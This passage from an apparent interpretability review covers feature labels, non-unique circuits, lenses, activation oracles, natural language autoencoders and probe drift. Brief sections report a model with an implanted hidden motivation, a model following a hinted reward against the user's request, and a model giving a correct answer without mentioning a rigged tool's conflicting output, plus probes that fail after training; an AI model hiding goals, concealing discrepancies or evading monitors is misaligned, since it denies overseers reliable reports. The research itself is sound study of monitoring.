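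To check the groups, the researchers tried to swap one answer for another. For example, they suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota, and the answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. The table shows how often the target answer appeared after these swaps and after swaps that used the same number of random features from the same layers.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
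|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

How influential the features are doesn't explain the gap either. For state capitals, swapping the most influential features regardless of label succeeded only 4.2% of the time. In another comparison, with Texas as the target, automatic and human-made groups did about equally well, succeeding for 40 and 38 of the 49 other states, respectively.

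The swaps are better evidence for the labels than for the route from city to state to capital. Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as successful if any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked, and they searched for the best strength. A swap could therefore produce "Austin" by amplifying features that promote that answer, without any step through Texas. They also found that random features often suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, so suppressing an answer is weak evidence for a label. Producing a different, predicted answer is much stronger evidence.

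### When to trust the label on a group

Sometimes a label fits a group of features but no single feature in it. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. The label "say 'during'" may describe several features together, even though each covers only some of the contexts. Grouping can also help explain a feature with several meanings. One feature in the Michael Jordan group responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name, but only the Jordan meaning matters on a prompt about him. The group's label therefore applies to that prompt or similar ones, not to everything the features respond to.

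A researcher who groups features after seeing the graph can usually find a group that fits the expected explanation. A test of the whole group can also succeed because of a few strong members. A group's label is better supported than a label on one of its features if the researcher chooses the group before testing it, its members push the output in the same direction, and changing them produces a specific answer that changing equally large or influential sets of other features doesn't.

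A label for a single feature can be better supported than a label for a group when researchers can check the feature on every relevant input. For sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 possible problems. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text examples, but the plots showed that it represented "6 plus 9". They would have missed this difference if they had simply grouped the feature with others that promote 5.

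## Whether only one pathway fits the evidence

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the chosen tests. The term comes from statistics, where a model's parameters are identifiable if the data allow only one set of values.

### Two ways to compute XOR

The exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs *a* and *b* is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One procedure checks for "*a* or *b*" and then excludes the case where both are present. Another checks for "*a* without *b*" and "*b* without *a*", and returns 1 if either is true.

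| *a* | *b* | *a* or *b* | *a* and *b* | *a* without *b* | *b* without *a* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both procedures give the right answer for every input, so a network's outputs can't reveal which one it uses, if it uses either.

Looking at the activations helps, but it may not settle the matter. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons,

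*p* = ReLU(3*a* − 2*b*) and *q* = ReLU(3*b* − 2*a*),

and answers 1 if *p* + *q* is above 2.5. The value of *p* is 3 if only *a* is present, 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. If only values above 2 count as "yes", *p* means "*a* without *b*", *q* means "*b* without *a*", and the last step is an "or". If any positive value counts as "yes", *p* just means "*a*", *q* means "*b*", and the last step computes the whole XOR. Both readings fit every activation that the four inputs produce.

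A swap can distinguish the two readings. Suppose the network runs on *a* = 0, *b* = 1, but *p* is replaced with 3, the value it takes when *a* = 1, *b* = 0. The first reading predicts an output of 1, because both halves of the "or" are now true. The second predicts 0, because *a* and *b* now both seem to be present. The sum is 6, so the network outputs 1 and the second reading is wrong. The first reading correctly predicts the output for every swap of this kind.

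### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction turns this idea into a general test of whether a simple algorithm describes a network's internal steps. The researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network's activations, replaces that part's value with its value from another input, and makes the same swap in the algorithm. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and its accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Swaps can produce states that never occur with ordinary inputs, such as *p* = *q* = 3, so the test covers cases that recorded activations don't. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. The assignment of variables to parts of the network is therefore a separate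 claim.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such methods lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways:

- They tried every subnetwork, or circuit, with the rest of the network removed. 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron that fitted its activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
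- They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted the network, with 159 assignments that had perfect interchange accuracy.

Many of the 45,543 explanations are probably minor variations of one another, such as circuits that differ by one unnecessary neuron. The second result is more serious because two different algorithms passed a strict causal test in the same network.

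As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show this.

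### When the mapping does the work

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often transform the activation *h* before making a swap. They apply a reversible map φ, replace some entries of φ(*h*) with those from another input, and apply φ⁻¹ to convert the result back to an activation. If φ is a rotation, the swapped entries correspond to directions in the activation space, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes. The definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

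In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the map φ is unrestricted, essentially any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs never produce the same activation in a layer, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. Roughly, φ can then serve as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activation, work out the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and store that value in the chosen entries. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The match is therefore perfect even if the algorithm is contained only in φ and not in the network.

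They also trained such maps on indirect object identification, a common test. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

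The maps did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from their training data, so testing on new content can expose at least some false matches. Restricting φ to linear maps also helps, although even these sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the concept linearly. They have no general rule for other cases, where a more flexible map could detect real structure or create a false match, as an overly powerful probe can.

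### Different circuits for the same task

Searches of pre-trained language models can also find different circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for small sets of connections in GPT-2 that could identify the indirect object with all other connections set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of roughly 32,500 possible connections, and both were 100% accurate. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appeared in at least one of the circuits. Over 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared every time.

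Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no unique mechanism for the task. But those 11 connections were more than 90% accurate by themselves, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. Without these three, the researchers found no circuit for the whole task that was more than 80% accurate, although they found good circuits for each order of the names separately. The low overlap figure counts every connection equally, so it understates how much the circuits depend on the same few. Still, removing any one of the three from the full model hardly affected its accuracy.

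The choice of method can also change the conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran the same task on GPT-2 with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule converted each into a short statement about which layers mattered and how many components were involved. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

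Much of this variation comes from the size of the circuits. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in the choice between early, middle and late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about location, but less than a reader who saw only one circuit would assume.

Mahale also argues that the circuits use different mechanisms, rather than versions of the same one, because they tend to be right on different examples. Given their accuracy, they agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is weak evidence of different mechanisms because accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. Circuits near 51% are almost guessing, and those near 95% make too few mistakes for comparing them to reveal much about how the circuits work.

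Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached the opposite conclusion using a simpler task, in which a model continues a repeated sequence. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. Circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections. But connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and swapping internal states between them did not disrupt the task. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

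The same tests did detect a difference in small models that used two separate rules. But they compared connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences in the features inside a component. Makou and colleagues also found that researchers can overestimate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points if they keep every connection leaving a selected component instead of only the selected connections.

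Different circuits can also reflect real differences between examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may use several mechanisms for what people call one task. The paper groups examples by how the model processes them and finds a circuit for each group. This would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that the two name orders allow circuits that the task as a whole does not.

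### A readable circuit that the model doesn't use

Searching for a small, accurate circuit can also create a mechanism that the full model doesn't have. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Pruning these models gave circuits about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar performance. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

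A later replication again found small circuits that looked easy to interpret, but further tests showed that some were unfaithful to the model. The researcher pruned a model to do a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the rule. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes. Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One responded to female names in the pruned model but to male names in the original, and another detected questions only after pruning.

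The clearest failure involved sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". During pruning, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could get the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the original model was right 81% of the time, so it must usually have relied on the first name. Many of the pruned circuits relied on the second name and were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

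These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. The replication replaced the values of removed nodes with zero, while the original work used their average values, which may be more faithful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained one at a time. One suggestion for better pruning is to remove many random or deliberately difficult subsets of the nodes outside the pathway, because removing all of them at once allows errors to cancel out.

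### Alternative groups of neurons

The company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". The riddle asks who killed the father of the film's main character, so Simba is the intermediate step. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires, using three smaller models and similar two-step questions. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). He tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

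The full group of neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while random neurons never did. Between one and eight neurons were enough, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had lower confidence in its original answer, compared with 4 of the other 13, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

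Activations from an unrelated two-step question also greatly reduced the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect is general disruption. The results therefore don't establish that each subset contains the concept "Simba".

A second experiment shows how easily a group of neurons can be mislabeled. Twelve neurons seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the twelve neurons' activations with those from questions about *other* capitals changed nothing, because the activations were almost the same for every question. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that they represented any particular capital. A comparison with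 random neurons alone would not have revealed this.

### Replies to non-uniqueness

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe different quantities but make identical predictions. This is reasonable when the explanations agree, but the two pronoun circuits disagreed when both names had the same gender.

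Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, replace uniqueness with equivalence. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To compare two models, they make variants of each by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. In each of *n* rounds, they check for both models whether the model's activations are at least as similar to its own variant's as to the other model's. If *s* is the number of times this is true, the score is

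1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If the models are indistinguishable, about half of the 2*n* checks succeed, so *s* ≈ *n* and the score is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, *s* = 2*n* and the score is 0.

They tested this on 600 small models built to use six known procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Models with the same procedure scored high. The four procedures that sorted the list, each in a different way, averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the two that counted duplicates. The score can therefore reflect partial similarity. On the indirect-object task, models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored much higher with each other than with the other family, as earlier circuit studies had suggested. The method does not identify the shared interpretation, and it needs a circuit as its starting point. If several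 circuits are possible, the choice of circuit could affect the result.

Whether two pathways are equivalent also depends on the level of description. Two sorting procedures can both fit the description "sort, then check" but differ in their individual steps. Researchers could choose the level in advance, but each level has drawbacks. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples of a task but overlap heavily between tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. Fixing another choice in advance may not remove the disagreement either. When Mahale fixed the measure used to evaluate circuits, which was the most influential setting, the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs.

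A third approach is to report what all the valid explanations share. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) prunes one attribution graph at several thresholds and keeps only the edges that survive every time. In one example, the three pruned graphs had 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges, and the consensus had 625. The consensus retained 78% of the influence on the output, compared with 93% for all the edges that survived at least once. In a separate test on 20 prompts, restoring the consensus parts of a damaged run recovered more of the original answer than restoring comparable parts.

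The consensus in this example has the same size and influence as the smallest graph. We would expect this if looser thresholds only add edges, so the agreement adds little information beyond what the strictest threshold provides alone. Parekh notes that stability measures agreement between settings, not whether an edge is causally correct. The graphs also come from the same transcoder, so comparing them can't reveal either features that depend on its random seed or the skipped steps described in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

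Agreement between explanations is more informative when they come from separate searches, as in Makou and colleagues' experiment. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit, and proposes guarantees that the circuit will remain stable. But even a circuit found with every set of examples could be wrong if all the sets have the same gap. For example, if every sentence has one man and one woman, adding more such sentences would not show which name a circuit uses.

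### Spare copies and rival meanings

Different explanations can all be correct if they give the same concept label to different parts of the network. If two groups of neurons both represent Simba, the label "Simba" is right for each of them, but it would be wrong to call either group *the* place where the model represents Simba. This matters for deleting or monitoring the concept, because a group that is overlooked can still affect the answer.

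Redundancy is more of a problem for claims about pathways than for concept labels. Suppose a model can reach "Austin" both through Texas and through a direct association with Dallas. The label "Texas" may still be correct, but the claim that the answer depends on Texas is false if the direct route is enough.

A label is in doubt when two explanations give different meanings to the same state. The labels "the first name is female" and "the second name is male" fit equally well as long as every sentence has one man and one woman. To choose between them, a researcher has to find an input or a swap for which they predict different results, such as a sentence about two women. Until then, the evidence supports only what the labels share, which is that the state distinguishes sentences where a woman comes first from those where a man does.

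## Translating activations into words

Most labels discussed so far are short names for a direction, a feature or a group of features. Other methods turn a whole activation into words. The simplest produce a ranked list of single tokens, while the most ambitious train a language model to write several sentences. Sentences can express much more than a label, but they contain more claims that could be wrong.

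### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A transformer scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation by a matrix *W*, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activation *h* of a middle layer:

scores = *W* norm(*h*)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The tokens with the highest scores serve as a description of *h*. This works fairly well in late layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. In earlier layers the top tokens often make no sense, since the model may store a concept along one direction there and along another at the end.

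The Jacobian lens corrects for this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a tiny change in a layer's activation at one token affects the final activations at that token and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*) over all tokens *t* and *t*′ ≥ *t*

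scores = *W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*)

Suppose an activation has two numbers. In the final layer the first stands for "spider" and the second for "eight", but in a middle layer the order is reversed, so *J* swaps the two numbers. If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens would translate the middle activation (0.1, 0.9) as "eight". The Jacobian lens first turns it into (0.9, 0.1) and gets "spider". If *J* left every activation unchanged, the two lenses would be identical.

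Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to produce a word from the use of a concept in one prompt. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens gives "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this state, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged, and the model's answer changed to "6".

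On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping "spider" took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer itself. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8", because in that case both swaps should work at the same depth.

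The lens's directions can express only a small part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations as sums of a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, and the sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. They then built a separate direction for each unstated concept from average activations, and split it into the part the lens could express and the remainder. Swapping the part the lens could express changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts, although that part contained only 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers also held the lens's readings for the concept at their original values.

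We should expect some of this difference, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the output. It is more surprising that some tasks hardly depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage followed by a question, and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one at the question's tokens. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

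The passage did not change, so the model could have taken the language from it. A second test avoided this problem by making the swap at every token. The model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not affect where it broke the lines. When asked directly for a line's length, the model answered "46" before the swap and "65" after.

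Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. Doing this across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Some kinds of reasoning therefore seem to depend on a small set of states that can be put into words, while much of the model's processing continues without them. In the Spanish test, "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often whether or not the task depended on it, so the lens, like a probe, can detect a concept that the model isn't using for the task.

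### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to receive another model's activations and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on question answering, classification and predicting the text around an activation. In one example, the model under study had learned a game in which it gave hints about the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the word and the aim of the game.

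Oracles are convenient because a researcher can ask about almost anything, but a correct answer may not come from the model's internal reasoning. The oracle might reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that (text inversion), or it might rely on its own general knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tasks in which text inversion could not help, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all of them. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, an oracle gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem.

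A probe did better at detecting sycophancy, where a model adapts its answer to please the user. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the probe scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers tested it on its own training data, so the true figure is probably lower.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers and tokens at once. These changes may help, but its authors expect the largest gains from a better unsupervised training task.

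### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need questions or correct answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads *z* and tries to recover *h*. Training minimises the average squared error:

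*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with that of always guessing the mean activation *h̄*:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some autoencoders produced garbled text even as their FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start", in which they show Claude Opus 4.5 many text fragments and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then train both copies on these answers, which brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

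Next, the verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations, and reinforcement learning favours those that give smaller reconstruction errors. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from its initial style. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6–0.8.

### The rabbit and the mouse

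Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before starting the second line. Earlier work with attribution graphs had found the same behaviour in Haiku 3.5.

To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

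Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at the line break. With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result shows that a direction derived from the description can affect the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence of a plan. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus nearly always gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, which didn't add any number to the text, produced a direction that made odd answers more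 common.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since either would respond to the steering in the same way. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but it does show that the state affects the choice.

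### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the reply, and before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. Across five conversations with different languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

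The researchers suspected that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's native language. This could happen if someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

Finding the faulty data supports the explanation even if individual descriptions were inaccurate. The case also shows an advantage over oracles, because nobody had to think to ask whether the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker.

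### How many of the claims are true

The description that mentioned the rabbit also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Such invented details are called confabulations. In an analysis of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were correct, but only 28% of claims about particular people, places or other entities and 24% of claims about details were. For example, a description might get the dynasty right for a passage about Korean history but name a historical source that the passage doesn't mention.

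Better reconstruction does not necessarily make the claims more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so they expected training to reduce confabulation, but the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation and writing defects increased as the reconstruction improved. In the four open autoencoders Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported by the source text.

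Given only these descriptions, another language model could still pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. A description can therefore be informative about an activation even if most of its statements are false.

Šekrst and Geld explain this by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing it. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "cats" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about cats. The reconstructor could learn the reversed code and recover both activations perfectly, although every description would be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes and found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced the FVE. This rules out a code that depends on exact wording, but not one that swaps cats and dogs, because paraphrasing and translation would preserve the swap.

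### Starting from false descriptions

In an experiment cited by Lek and colleagues, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested whether training would correct a verbaliser that started out making false claims. They trained two autoencoders on the small language model Qwen2.5-7B. They gave one a normal warm start and warm-started the other on false statements related to each text, which Claude wrote. One statement placed the origins of a Latin American textile art in Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each autoencoder's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

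| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, but 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible. Training made the second autoencoder's claims only slightly more accurate, while the normal autoencoder's claims became less accurate.

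Training did remove some kinds of unwanted text. Zhang and Turner added a demand for the destruction of Carthage to the end of every description in the warm start, and the demand disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false detail that varies with the input can help the reconstructor, so it may survive training.

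Zhang and Turner offer two hypotheses for the high FVE. The first is that a few true elements are enough to produce it. Even when Claude invented everything else, it almost always quoted the text's last words correctly. In a separate run, they kept only the final paragraph of each normal description, which concerns the last token, and still reached an FVE of 0.67.

The second hypothesis is that the false claims follow a pattern. If texts about exercise lead to one kind of invention and texts about cooking to another, the reconstructor can learn what each kind implies. An experiment on a larger Qwen model offers some support. About 90% of the specific claims in the descriptions had no support in the text, yet replacing the names, numbers and quotations lowered the FVE by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.07 for rewriting the topics and styles. However, some of these quotations probably included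 the correct last words, so the result also fits the first hypothesis, and both hypotheses could easily be true.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and Zhang and Turner used only 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's setup for the same model. The normal autoencoder was also much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, even though the Opus autoencoder had a lower FVE of 0.61. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to larger models. But one counterexample shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, and the comparison with Opus suggests that FVE is a poor way to rank autoencoders by accuracy.

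### Rewarding something other than reconstruction

Part of the problem may be that the usual loss doesn't reward some true information. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the average of left and right is zero, so the description doesn't help a reconstructor that must give a single answer. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. If that copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" helps by ruling out "up".

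This reduced the share of unsupported claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points on the three models, with similar usefulness overall, but 61–73% of claims were still unsupported.

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model check descriptions against the text during the last 50 training steps, which made the claims considerably more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The remedy also works only for claims that can be checked against the text, but researchers usually want to know what the text doesn't reveal.

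Some evidence suggests that the descriptions contain such information. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a book's period and a blogger's age. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. But the verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may have made inferences that the original model did not.

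Results for reasoning are less encouraging. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested whether open autoencoders could reveal how a model solved maths problems without writing out its steps, and answered "possibly, but definitely not reliably". Bazzani and Mossing found that training beyond the first 100 steps did not make descriptions better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

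### Reading for themes

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the developers say they read descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm findings by other means before fully trusting them. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because these are more often true. This is sensible, but the same verbaliser could repeat a mistake, so recurrence is not independent confirmation. Thematic claims can also be wrong: with 64% accuracy for Opus 4.6, more than a third would be.

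Descriptions can still be a useful source of hypotheses. Anthropic tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had an implanted hidden motivation. AI investigators without access to the training data identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts when they had an NLA, and in less than 3% when they did not. The compute required limits wider use, since the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each activation.

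In another case, Opus 4.6 answered an arithmetic problem using a code execution tool that researchers had rigged to return 492, but it reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. That conclusion rests mainly on the timing of words in the descriptions rather than on the attribution graph.

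## Whether meanings survive further training

Developers often train a finished network further, for example by fine-tuning it on a smaller, more specialised set of examples or by using reinforcement learning to reward good answers. Both methods change the network's weights, but a CAV, probe or SAE made for the old version stays the same. A label such as "medical" can then become inaccurate because the activations have shifted, the concept's direction has rotated, or the network now uses the same direction for something else.

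### Shift, rotation and reuse

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. In the original model, medical texts produce the activation (2, 0) and all other texts produce (0, 0), so the direction (1, 0) gets the label "medical". A detector flags any text whose activation has a first number above 1.

A shift moves every activation by the same amount. If an update subtracts 1.2 from the first number, medical texts end up at (0.8, 0) and the others at (−1.2, 0). The difference between the groups is still (2, 0), so the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 1, but the detector no longer flags anything. Lowering its threshold to −0.2 fixes this. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a real case in which activations for harmful texts crossed a fixed probe's boundary but remained easy to separate from those for harmless ones.

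In a rotation, medical texts might move to (1.73, 1) while the others stay at (0, 0). The new direction is 30 degrees from the old one, a cosine of 0.87. The detector still works because 1.73 is above its threshold of 1. After a rotation of 70 degrees, the first number would be 0.68, and the detector would miss every medical text. A newly trained probe would find the new direction in both cases.

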